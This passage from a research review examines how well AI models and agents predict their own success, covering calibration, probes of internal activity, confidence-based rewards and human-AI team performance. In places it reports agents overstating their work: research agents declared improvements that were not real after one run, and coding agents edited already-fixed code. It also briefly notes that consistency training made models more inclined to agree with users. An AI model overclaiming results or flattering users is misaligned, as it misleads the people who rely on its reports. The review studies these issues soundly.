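The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. For example, suppose a model starts at 60% on two tasks, then reaches 90% within a few steps on the one it will complete, but only near the end on the one it will fail. Its estimates distinguish the two tasks well for a while, but the gap closes as it becomes confident about both. Several Sonnet models' AUROC partly recovered when they reflected on the submitted work.

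Most of the OpenAI models predicted better as they worked. For four of them (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off), AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call. None of the Claude models improved significantly over that period.

Barkan and colleagues also expected reasoning models to notice when a repair was going wrong. Each family included two models that reasoned in hidden text, but these predicted success no better than the others, and some did worse. GPT-5.1 was among the models whose AUROC improved significantly, but only with reasoning off.

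### Do models favour their own work?

A bias toward their own work could explain why models are still overconfident when they finish. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had two models rate their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, which the researchers interpret as self-preference. Gemini rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%.

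The four averages have a simpler explanation than self-preference. Both judges rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini gave ratings about 20 points higher than GPT did, whichever model wrote the patch. Together, these two differences reproduce every average to within about a point, which leaves almost nothing for self-preference to explain. GPT's patches also succeeded more often in the main experiment, so some of the difference in their ratings was justified. The judges were still overconfident about both models' patches.

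A model may still rate work more favorably when it appears in the conversation as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches and rate them for correctness. When GPT-5 received its own patch in a user message in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Most of the change came from higher ratings for patches that did not work. In a related test of security ratings, telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

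An AUROC of 0.99 is far higher than any in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. Khullar and colleagues used an older set of public software problems and asked for each patch in one step, from files they had already selected. Such patches may be much easier to judge than those produced by a long search through a codebase. Some models may also have seen the correct patches in training.

### Why the two studies differ

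The studies disagree most about the middle of a task, where estimates fell for all three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues but rose for the Sonnet models tested by Barkan and colleagues. One likely reason is that the Sonnet models were judging their own work in progress, while the other estimates came from a model reading a record of work it had not done. The result from Khullar and colleagues makes this plausible, although it concerns finished patches rather than work in progress.

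The instructions also differed. Kaddour and colleagues asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which encourages doubt about almost any unfinished repair. The studies shared no models, and neither changed one of these conditions while keeping the rest fixed, so the causes remain uncertain.

GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was slightly lower after the work, while several older OpenAI models improved. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the interval around GPT-5.2-Codex's final 0.58 reaches 0.70, which is compatible with a moderate improvement. Barkan and colleagues used five times as many tasks, so their evidence on discrimination is stronger. Both studies found that models were still overconfident after finishing the work.

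### Newer models and other kinds of work

Later experiments confirm the overconfidence but find better discrimination at the end of a task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, on difficult research questions that required web searches. Each model stated its confidence at every step. Between the halfway point and the end, average confidence fell from 77% to 65%, while AUROC rose from about 0.60 to 0.85. The success rate was 31%, so the agents were still far too confident at the end, but their final estimates usually ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

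The improvement came late, and AUROC was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through a run. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction, which happened 8.5 times per run on one of the three sets of questions. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. It then dropped that search, so those ratings had little bearing on its final answer. Across runs, confidence was almost unrelated to correctness before the last change of direction and predicted it better over the next five steps. But those steps are also closer to the end of the run, so the agents may simply have had more evidence by then.

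Coding agents can't start again as easily, because their earlier edits stay in place. On 89 terminal tasks, three of the models changed direction less often and had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. This is much better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found after the work. Part of the gap may be because the terminal agents had seen the output of their own commands before giving a final estimate, while the reviewers in that study could only read the patch.

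As with single-step tasks, a high AUROC may come from recognising which tasks are hard rather than seeing how the current attempt is going. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that the number of steps can also mislead an analysis that pools steps from all attempts, because failing attempts often run longer. In three simulated environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of about 0.8 or more, while the small untrained agent's stated confidence was near chance. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing attempts at the same fraction of their length, but a developer watching a live attempt does not know what fraction of it is complete.

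Their results suggest waiting until the agent has finished before acting on its confidence. Of the research runs in which the agent's confidence was below 80% at the halfway point, 32% went on to succeed, so a developer who stopped them all would have lost those successes. At the end, only 5% of the runs with confidence below 80% were successes, although fewer than half of the failed runs were below this cut-off. Restarting a run when the agent's final confidence was low also gave more correct answers than making the agent reconsider midway, for a similar number of steps.

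Asking agents for estimates can affect their work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of having agents track their uncertainty. Across five models, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with all three methods on all five benchmarks, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66.

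The newest models are not all overconfident. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs from scratch and then predict their scores on hidden tests, rather than their chances of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting about 95% for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. But it scored 96.8% overall, compared with 82.0% for Sol, so it had almost no room to overestimate. On one program where both did badly, they predicted around 70% and scored 7% and 14.5%. Opus 5's caution may therefore be another case of the hard-easy effect.

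### When an agent's own tests mislead it

More evidence improves a prediction only if it distinguishes success from failure, and the tests that coding agents run on their own work often do this poorly. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extended software in stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it also passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. To allow for differences in difficulty, *FeatureArc* also compared attempts at the same stage. The hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests had passed and 47.9% of the time when the agent's own tests had failed. This difference is too small to justify a large increase in an agent's confidence when its tests pass.

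An agent's tests may miss the same requirement that its code misses. These tests were especially misleading in stages that followed a failed stage. When the agent's tests passed in those stages, the hidden tests passed only 24.5% of the time.

An agent should be somewhat more confident in its patch after passing more relevant tests, but not certain. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test in 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent had run the test file or module that contained the hidden tests, 72% of its patches were correct. When it had run other tests from the project or only a script of its own, 60% were correct. Even after the more relevant tests, 95% confidence would be far too high.

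Agents can also see a problem where none exists. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave four models software in which the reported bug was already fixed. All four still edited the code in most runs, though no change was needed. On ordinary repairs, GPT-5 submitted a patch every time and fixed the bug in 44% of runs, so submitting a patch did not indicate whether it had succeeded.

An agent doing research may base its next experiment on a result it has misjudged. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents that tried to speed up a model's training by changing its settings. Results often differed more between two runs with the same settings than they did when a setting was changed, yet the agents frequently declared an improvement after one run. Of the 324 follow-up experiments, 194 were based on an improvement that was not real.

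## Do models know themselves better than outsiders do, and can they learn to?

A coding agent that gives its repair a 73% chance of working may be using knowledge of its own abilities, or it may only be judging how hard the repair looks, which any capable observer could do. To find out which, researchers give a model and an outsider model the same records of the first model's successes and failures, then ask both to predict its results on new questions. If the first model has special knowledge of itself, it should predict better than the outsider. A stronger outsider could predict better just because it is stronger, so researchers usually also repeat the test with the roles swapped.

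### Predicting correct answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test with two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Each model trained on about 10,000 questions labeled by whether the target model had answered them correctly, then estimated the probability that the target's answer was correct for about 3,500 new questions. In one version the predicting model saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the target's answer. The table shows the AUROC of these predictions.

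| Predictor | Target | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Given only the question, Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did. Llama trailed it by 0.031 when predicting Qwen and by 0.006 when predicting itself. If neither model had special knowledge of itself, these gaps should be about equal. The difference between them would give each model an advantage of about 0.01 when predicting itself, which is small enough to be chance. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models also gives 0.01 or less.

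Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead. Llama was right 77.6% of the time about whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen was right about Llama 78.2% of the time. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly. Always predicting a correct answer would therefore have scored about as well, which makes AUROC the better evidence here.

When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. Qwen has more knowledge of the subject, so it can check the answers against that. Llama has less to check them against, and an error in its knowledge may lead it both to give a wrong answer and to judge that answer correct.

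A similar pattern appeared among five smaller models that had no training in prediction. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, and it predicted each of the other four (AUROC 0.82 to 0.84) better than it predicted itself (0.79).

If models have so little advantage in predicting themselves, a developer can train one predictor on the records of many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the questions, answers and results of eight models, including its own. It then predicted the results of its own answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 after training on its own records alone. The general version had eight times as many training examples, but seven eighths of them were about other models. On two models whose records were not in its training data, it also matched or beat predictors trained on those models' records.

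The general predictor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. Trained on MMLU, it ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a predictor trained on trivia did, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.105, compared with the other's 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data reduced its ECE to 0.031. Much of the predictor's skill seems to come from judging whether an answer is right, regardless of which model gave it. In a version whose only other inputs were the question and the chosen option, removing the target model's name lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847.

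### Predicting behaviour

Models compare better with outsiders at predicting what they will answer than at predicting whether their answer will be correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict simple properties of their own responses, such as the second letter of the answer they would give if asked to continue a list of animals. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts, without letting it write out its reasoning.

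Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, and giving it more examples did not close the gap. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was correct about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage.

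Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. This training included no further questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

The model may work out its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked to predict. This would also explain why the trained models could not predict the length of a response or the main character of a story they would write, since these outputs are too long to work out in one internal pass. But the advantage was also missing for some short answers. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's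 behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no advantage when two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their responses.

Predicting correctness requires more than working out the answer. A model that can work out that its answer will be "Lyon" can also predict the answer's second letter, but whether "Lyon" is correct depends on a fact about the world, which the model may have wrong. It can still use indirect evidence, such as how much more likely it is to answer "Lyon" than the alternatives. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could turn this likelihood into a stated confidence.

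### Reading success from inside a model

Such evidence does exist inside models before they start to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the last token of each question. The activity is a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The score of a new question is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint:

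score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|

Here *h* is the activity for the new question, *m* is the midpoint of the two averages and *w* is their difference. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for correct answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and *m* is (2.5, 1). A question with activity (4, 2) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.7. The positive score means the question's activity is closer to the average for correct answers. The score can be used to rank questions, but it is not a probability.

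Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the direction with trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with classifiers that used only the text of the question, and report how far its AUROC exceeded that of the best alternative, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| New questions | Advantage in AUROC points |
|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 28 to 39 |
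| Birth years of notable people | 10 to 22 |
| Countries of cities | 5 to 18 |
| Olympic gold medals | 4 to 15 |

On trivia itself, one of the text classifiers was slightly better than the internal direction at predicting success. Its skill did not carry over to new subjects, which suggests that it had learned which trivia topics the model was good at, while the internal direction reflected something more general. But no method predicted success on maths word problems well.

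Extended reasoning can also make internal signals harder to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B before the model generated anything. At the high reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76, so the signals still held information that was not encoded along a single direction.

The probes in these results may be detecting something that another model's activity would also reflect, such as how obscure a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting whether a model would answer correctly from its own activity and, separately, from the activity of other models reading the same question. On full test sets, other models' activity predicted correctness about as well as the model's own for two of the three target models on factual questions, and for all three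 on maths.

Agreement between the models may have hidden a difference. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A predictor that knew only whether the other model would succeed would be right about the target on those questions, without any information specific to the target, and wrong on all the rest.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only where the two models' results differed. On factual questions, a model's own activity now had an advantage of about 5%. This held for every target model on all three sets of factual questions. On maths there was still no advantage. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on what it happened to retain from training, while a maths problem may be similarly difficult for all models.

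The 5% probably overstates how much private information helps in ordinary use. The way the questions were selected makes any signal about the other model's success misleading, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. The selected questions are also only a fifth of the total.

### How the findings fit together

A model's internal activity can be used to predict its success well even if the model has little special self-knowledge, because most of the predictive information is about the question. Only a small part, which concerns the recall of facts, seems to be private to the model. That part would hardly show in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, because they tested on all questions, including the many on which the models presumably agreed.

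Poor reporting cannot explain their result, because they trained the models to predict success, and that training could have taught the models to use any private signal. Poor reporting can explain why a probe got more information from the internal states of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested than those models gave in their stated confidence. The probe had learned from labelled results which internal pattern precedes a correct answer. The models had not been trained to predict success, so the information could be present without affecting the confidence they stated.

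The same gap can affect answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict which multiple-choice option a model would give. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model chose only 17%. However, when the model gave different answers to the same question on two attempts, the probe did no better than chance at matching each attempt to its answer. It seems to have detected information the model had about the question rather than the answer a particular attempt would produce.

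A developer who already uses everything visible in a model's output to predict its errors may gain little from also using the model's internal activity. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added internal activity to a predictor that already used the visible information. AUROC rose by 0.03 and 0.06 for two models on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a task where the output already revealed most errors.

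### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and learns to repeat what earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence does not affect the reward, so a model loses nothing by attaching 99% confidence to a guess. Answering "I don't know" also earns 0, so guessing instead can raise the reward but never lower it.

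In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence after its answer and subtracted its squared error from the reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 90% but only 0.04 at 20%. The subtracted term is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the average reward is

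*p* × 1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being correct, *p*. Its average reward is then *p*², so the reward also favors answers that are more likely to be correct. If the model has a 60% chance of being correct, its average reward is 0.36 when it states 60% and 0.27 when it states 90%.

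If a model were rewarded only for calibration, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always remove this incentive. With a logarithmic calibration penalty, a calibrated model with a 50% chance of being correct would score −0.19 on average (0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69), while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

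Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. They also trained it separately on maths problems. Each version then answered new questions of the same kind and questions from other tests.

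| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | Same kind | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | | With confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| | Six other tests | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | | With confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Same kind | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | | With confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
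| | Five other tests | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | | With confidence | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The first row shows the result a model would get if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer, since it was wrong 37% of the time. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on this kind of question, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, which recalibration alone can't do. But the resulting Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for a constant forecast of 62%, so the model's confidence was still only moderately informative.

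Part of the improvement carried over to other tests. The calibration error there was about half of what the usual reward produced, and well below the original model's ECE of 0.40 and 0.45 on the two groups of tests. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at more than 20 percentage points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be correct.

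A separate classifier, trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers, was better than the model trained with the new reward at ranking maths answers (AUROC 0.78) but worse on other tests (0.55). Damani and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to solve problems and judge its solutions together can use the same internal information for both. Another possible reason is that its confidence had to keep adjusting as its accuracy improved during training.

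The trained model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip this analysis, its ECE on questions like those it had trained on rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

### Training for consistency

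The models in these experiments gave their confidence after answering. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how to train a model to give it beforehand. The model states its chance of answering a question correctly, then attempts the question several times. A scoring rule such as the Brier score compares the stated chance with the share of correct attempts. If the model states 90% and gets seven out of ten attempts right, the squared error is 0.04, and training would push its next forecast towards 70%.

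The target is nearly the same as in the P(IK) experiments by Kadavath and colleagues. Pres and colleagues treat this target as one case of a broader aim, making a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour. The same kind of training could apply to a claim such as "My accuracy on math questions is about 70%", or to an explanation of why the model refused one request and not another. A model's own outputs can be enough to check some of its other self-descriptions, but checking its forecasts of success requires correct answers from outside.

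Consistency alone is a poor goal, because a model that fails every question and predicts failure is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpful and correct answers. They also cite work in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. Their position paper supports the method with arguments rather than a measured gain in calibration. The results of Damani and colleagues make it plausible that such training would work on familiar tasks, but give less reason to expect accurate forecasts on new ones.

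### Learning from earlier contracts

A model might also correct its forecasts without training, by seeing how its earlier attempts turned out. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, where each model received nine of the one-dollar programming contracts in a row. The model stated its chance of success before deciding whether to accept each contract, and it learned the result of every contract it accepted. The earlier contracts and results stayed in the conversation.

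These contracts were worth accepting above a 50% chance of success, because a success paid as much as a failure cost. With other stakes and a chance of success *p*, the average profit from accepting is *p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss, which is positive when

*p* > loss / (loss + gain)

If a failure cost three dollars and a success still paid one, the threshold would be 75%, and overconfidence would be more expensive.

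Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed. Nine contracts, each solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns. They ran one trial for each pattern, so exactly half of the contracts at each position were solvable. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average, while one that predicted perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

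Some models learned to earn money. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became far more selective, accepting the ideal half of contracts by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and kept earning about nothing. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

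The successful models did not become much better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, and Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve. Declining more often helped Sonnet 3.5 because its forecasts already ranked contracts better than chance. Suppose a model gains a dollar for each contract it solves and loses a dollar for each one it fails. If it accepts 100 contracts and half are solvable, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 it rates highest, and 35 of these are solvable, it earns 35 − 15 = 20 dollars with the same ranking as before. If its ranking were no better than chance, about 25 of the 50 would be solvable and it would still break even.

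Every model remained overconfident, still forecasting an average chance of success above 50% after failing half of the tasks. Many of the larger models reduced the share of contracts they accepted much more than they lowered their stated chance of success. The instructions may have contributed, because they told models to treat past failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful. The experiment is weak evidence about whether models have special knowledge of themselves, since almost all of them succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

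Past results can also improve a model's forecasts about other models. Before asking Qwen3-32B to judge another model's answer, Xiao and colleagues showed it the five most similar earlier questions, with that model's answers and results. When judging answers from Gemma3-27B, Qwen3-32B's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.80 and its ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.12. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve, so using such records may require a fairly capable model.

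Barkan and colleagues also worked out how cautious each model was. Each model's decisions quite closely followed a threshold, a stated chance of success above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive. If a model with no profit so far has a threshold of 80%, and a gained dollar has a value of 1 and a lost dollar a value of −*v*, then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × *v* = 0. This makes *v* equal to 4, so the model acts as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good.

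All the models were cautious in this sense, which partly offset their inflated forecasts. If training corrected the forecasts but left the caution unchanged, the models would start turning down profitable work. For example, a calibrated model with an 80% threshold would turn down a contract it had a 70% chance of completing, even though accepting it would earn 40 cents on average.

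## When will a person and an AI together beat the AI alone?

A person and an AI together can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which Goh and colleagues (2024) had doctors diagnose cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

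The doctors who used GPT-4 did 2 points better than other doctors but 16 points worse than GPT-4 alone. The gain over doctors alone matters to a hospital that has to leave the decision to a doctor for legal or safety reasons. An AI system deciding whether to involve a doctor has to check for complementarity, which means comparing the team with whichever member does better alone.

### Who is right when they disagree?

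Suppose an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 70% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 56, only the AI on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6.

The person and the AI disagree on 38 questions. A team that always picked the right answer when they disagreed would score 94%, the highest score possible for a team that chooses between their two answers. A team that always follows the AI scores 80%. To beat that, the team has to pick the right answer in more than 24 (63%) of the 38 disagreements. If it tossed a coin each time, it would score 75%, worse than the AI alone.

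Equivalently, the team beats the AI only if more than half of its overrides, the cases where it rejects the AI's answer, are correct, because each correct override gains a point and each mistaken one loses a point. A person who overrode the AI in every disagreement would be right in only 14 of 38 cases, or 37%. The person therefore has to recognise in which disagreements the AI is likely to be wrong.

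People and AI systems often find the same questions hard, which makes their errors correlated. If *a* and *b* are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

share both get wrong = *ab* + *ρ* √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If the AI's error rate is 0.2, the person's is 0.3 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 15.2% of questions, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. The person can then correct the AI on only 4.8% of questions. The team's maximum accuracy falls to about 85%, and the team has to pick the right answer in 75% of disagreements to match the AI alone. At these error rates the correlation can't exceed 0.76, the point at which the person is wrong whenever the AI is and choosing between their answers can't beat the AI.

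| AI alone | Person alone | Error correlation | Disagreements | Ceiling | Right side needed in more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 42% | 91% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 0 | 38% | 94% | 63% |
| 80% | 70% | 0.5 | 20% | 85% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% | 0 | 34% | 97% | 79% |
| 90% | 70% | 0.5 | 20% | 90.1% | 99% |

A more accurate AI raises the maximum accuracy the pair can reach, but it leaves the person fewer errors to correct, so the person has to be more selective about overriding it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person can correct almost none of the AI's errors.

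The ceiling doesn't apply to a team that can find a new answer. Two partners who discuss a problem may solve it after both got it wrong alone.

### Doctors who override an AI

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that the override condition is necessary and sufficient for the team to beat the AI alone when the AI is the more accurate member and the team keeps every answer on which both agree. They also collected results from seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, and the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real systems. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how often doctors were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own diagnosis.

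| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final diagnosis | Correct overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

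In three studies, doctors working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, and in all three the doctors alone were at least as accurate as the AI. Where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, fewer than half of the doctors' overrides of it were correct.

The radiologists who read knee scans were hardly selective about when to keep their own diagnosis. It was right in 44% of all their disagreements with the AI, and in 46% of those where they kept it. The doctors who examined colorectal lesions were good at recognising when to accept the AI's diagnosis instead of their own. Their own was right in 58% of all disagreements, and in 79% of those where they kept it.

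Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. This may happen, but the counts can be explained without it. When the AI is more accurate, a doctor who disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong, so a doctor who is just as good at choosing between the two answers will make fewer correct overrides.

Some gains came from cases where the person and the AI had agreed. In the ulcerative colitis study, doctors changed to the right diagnosis in 52 cases where they and the AI had both been wrong, and abandoned a correct shared diagnosis in 15. The net gain of 37 cases accounts for about half of the team's small improvement over the doctors alone.

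### A review of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence on human-AI teams. The review combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of tasks, it uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

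Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Teams beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one experiment in the review, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, even though the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. If the person's and the AI's errors on the hotel reviews were independent, the team chose the right answer in about 60% of the cases where the two disagreed, but it needed 69% to beat the AI.

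Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The same pattern could arise more simply, because people who lean towards their own answer do better when that answer is usually right, even if they are no better at judging the AI. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer in half of the disagreements where it is right and in a tenth of those where it is wrong. In the example with an 80% AI and a 70% person, the team scores 80.6%, barely more than the AI. If the accuracies are swapped, the same behaviour produces 84.6%, which is 4.6 points more than the person alone.

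The type of task also mattered. Decisions between fixed options produced an average loss (*g* = −0.27), while tasks such as writing or making images produced an average gain (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 results came from the second kind of task, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds was statistically significant.

The average loss is a poor forecast for any particular team. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between results comes from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The results also changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

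The benchmark is also slightly too high for teams when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. If both have a true accuracy of 75% and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the higher of the two measured scores will average about 76%. The same selection bias inflates the score of the best of several models.

### Does generative AI change the result?

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were classifiers rather than language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, judge whether they qualified and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

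As in the earlier review, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the person or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The interval for the loss overlaps widely with the earlier review's, so the result doesn't show whether team performance has declined or stayed the same.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI can't show whether the person added anything to the AI. The review also excludes papers that haven't passed peer review, which probably leaves out many experiments with the newest models. Its human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

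Teams did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work this way could plausibly use the strengths of both, but those experiments may have differed in other ways, and the review made many such comparisons without correcting for their number. The maze experiment by Li and colleagues is a simple example of dividing work according to who has the advantage. GPT 5.6 Sol gave the first move to the person in 82.5% of games where the person had the shorter route, and in none of the others. But the only human players were four of the paper's authors.

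### Recent teams that beat the AI

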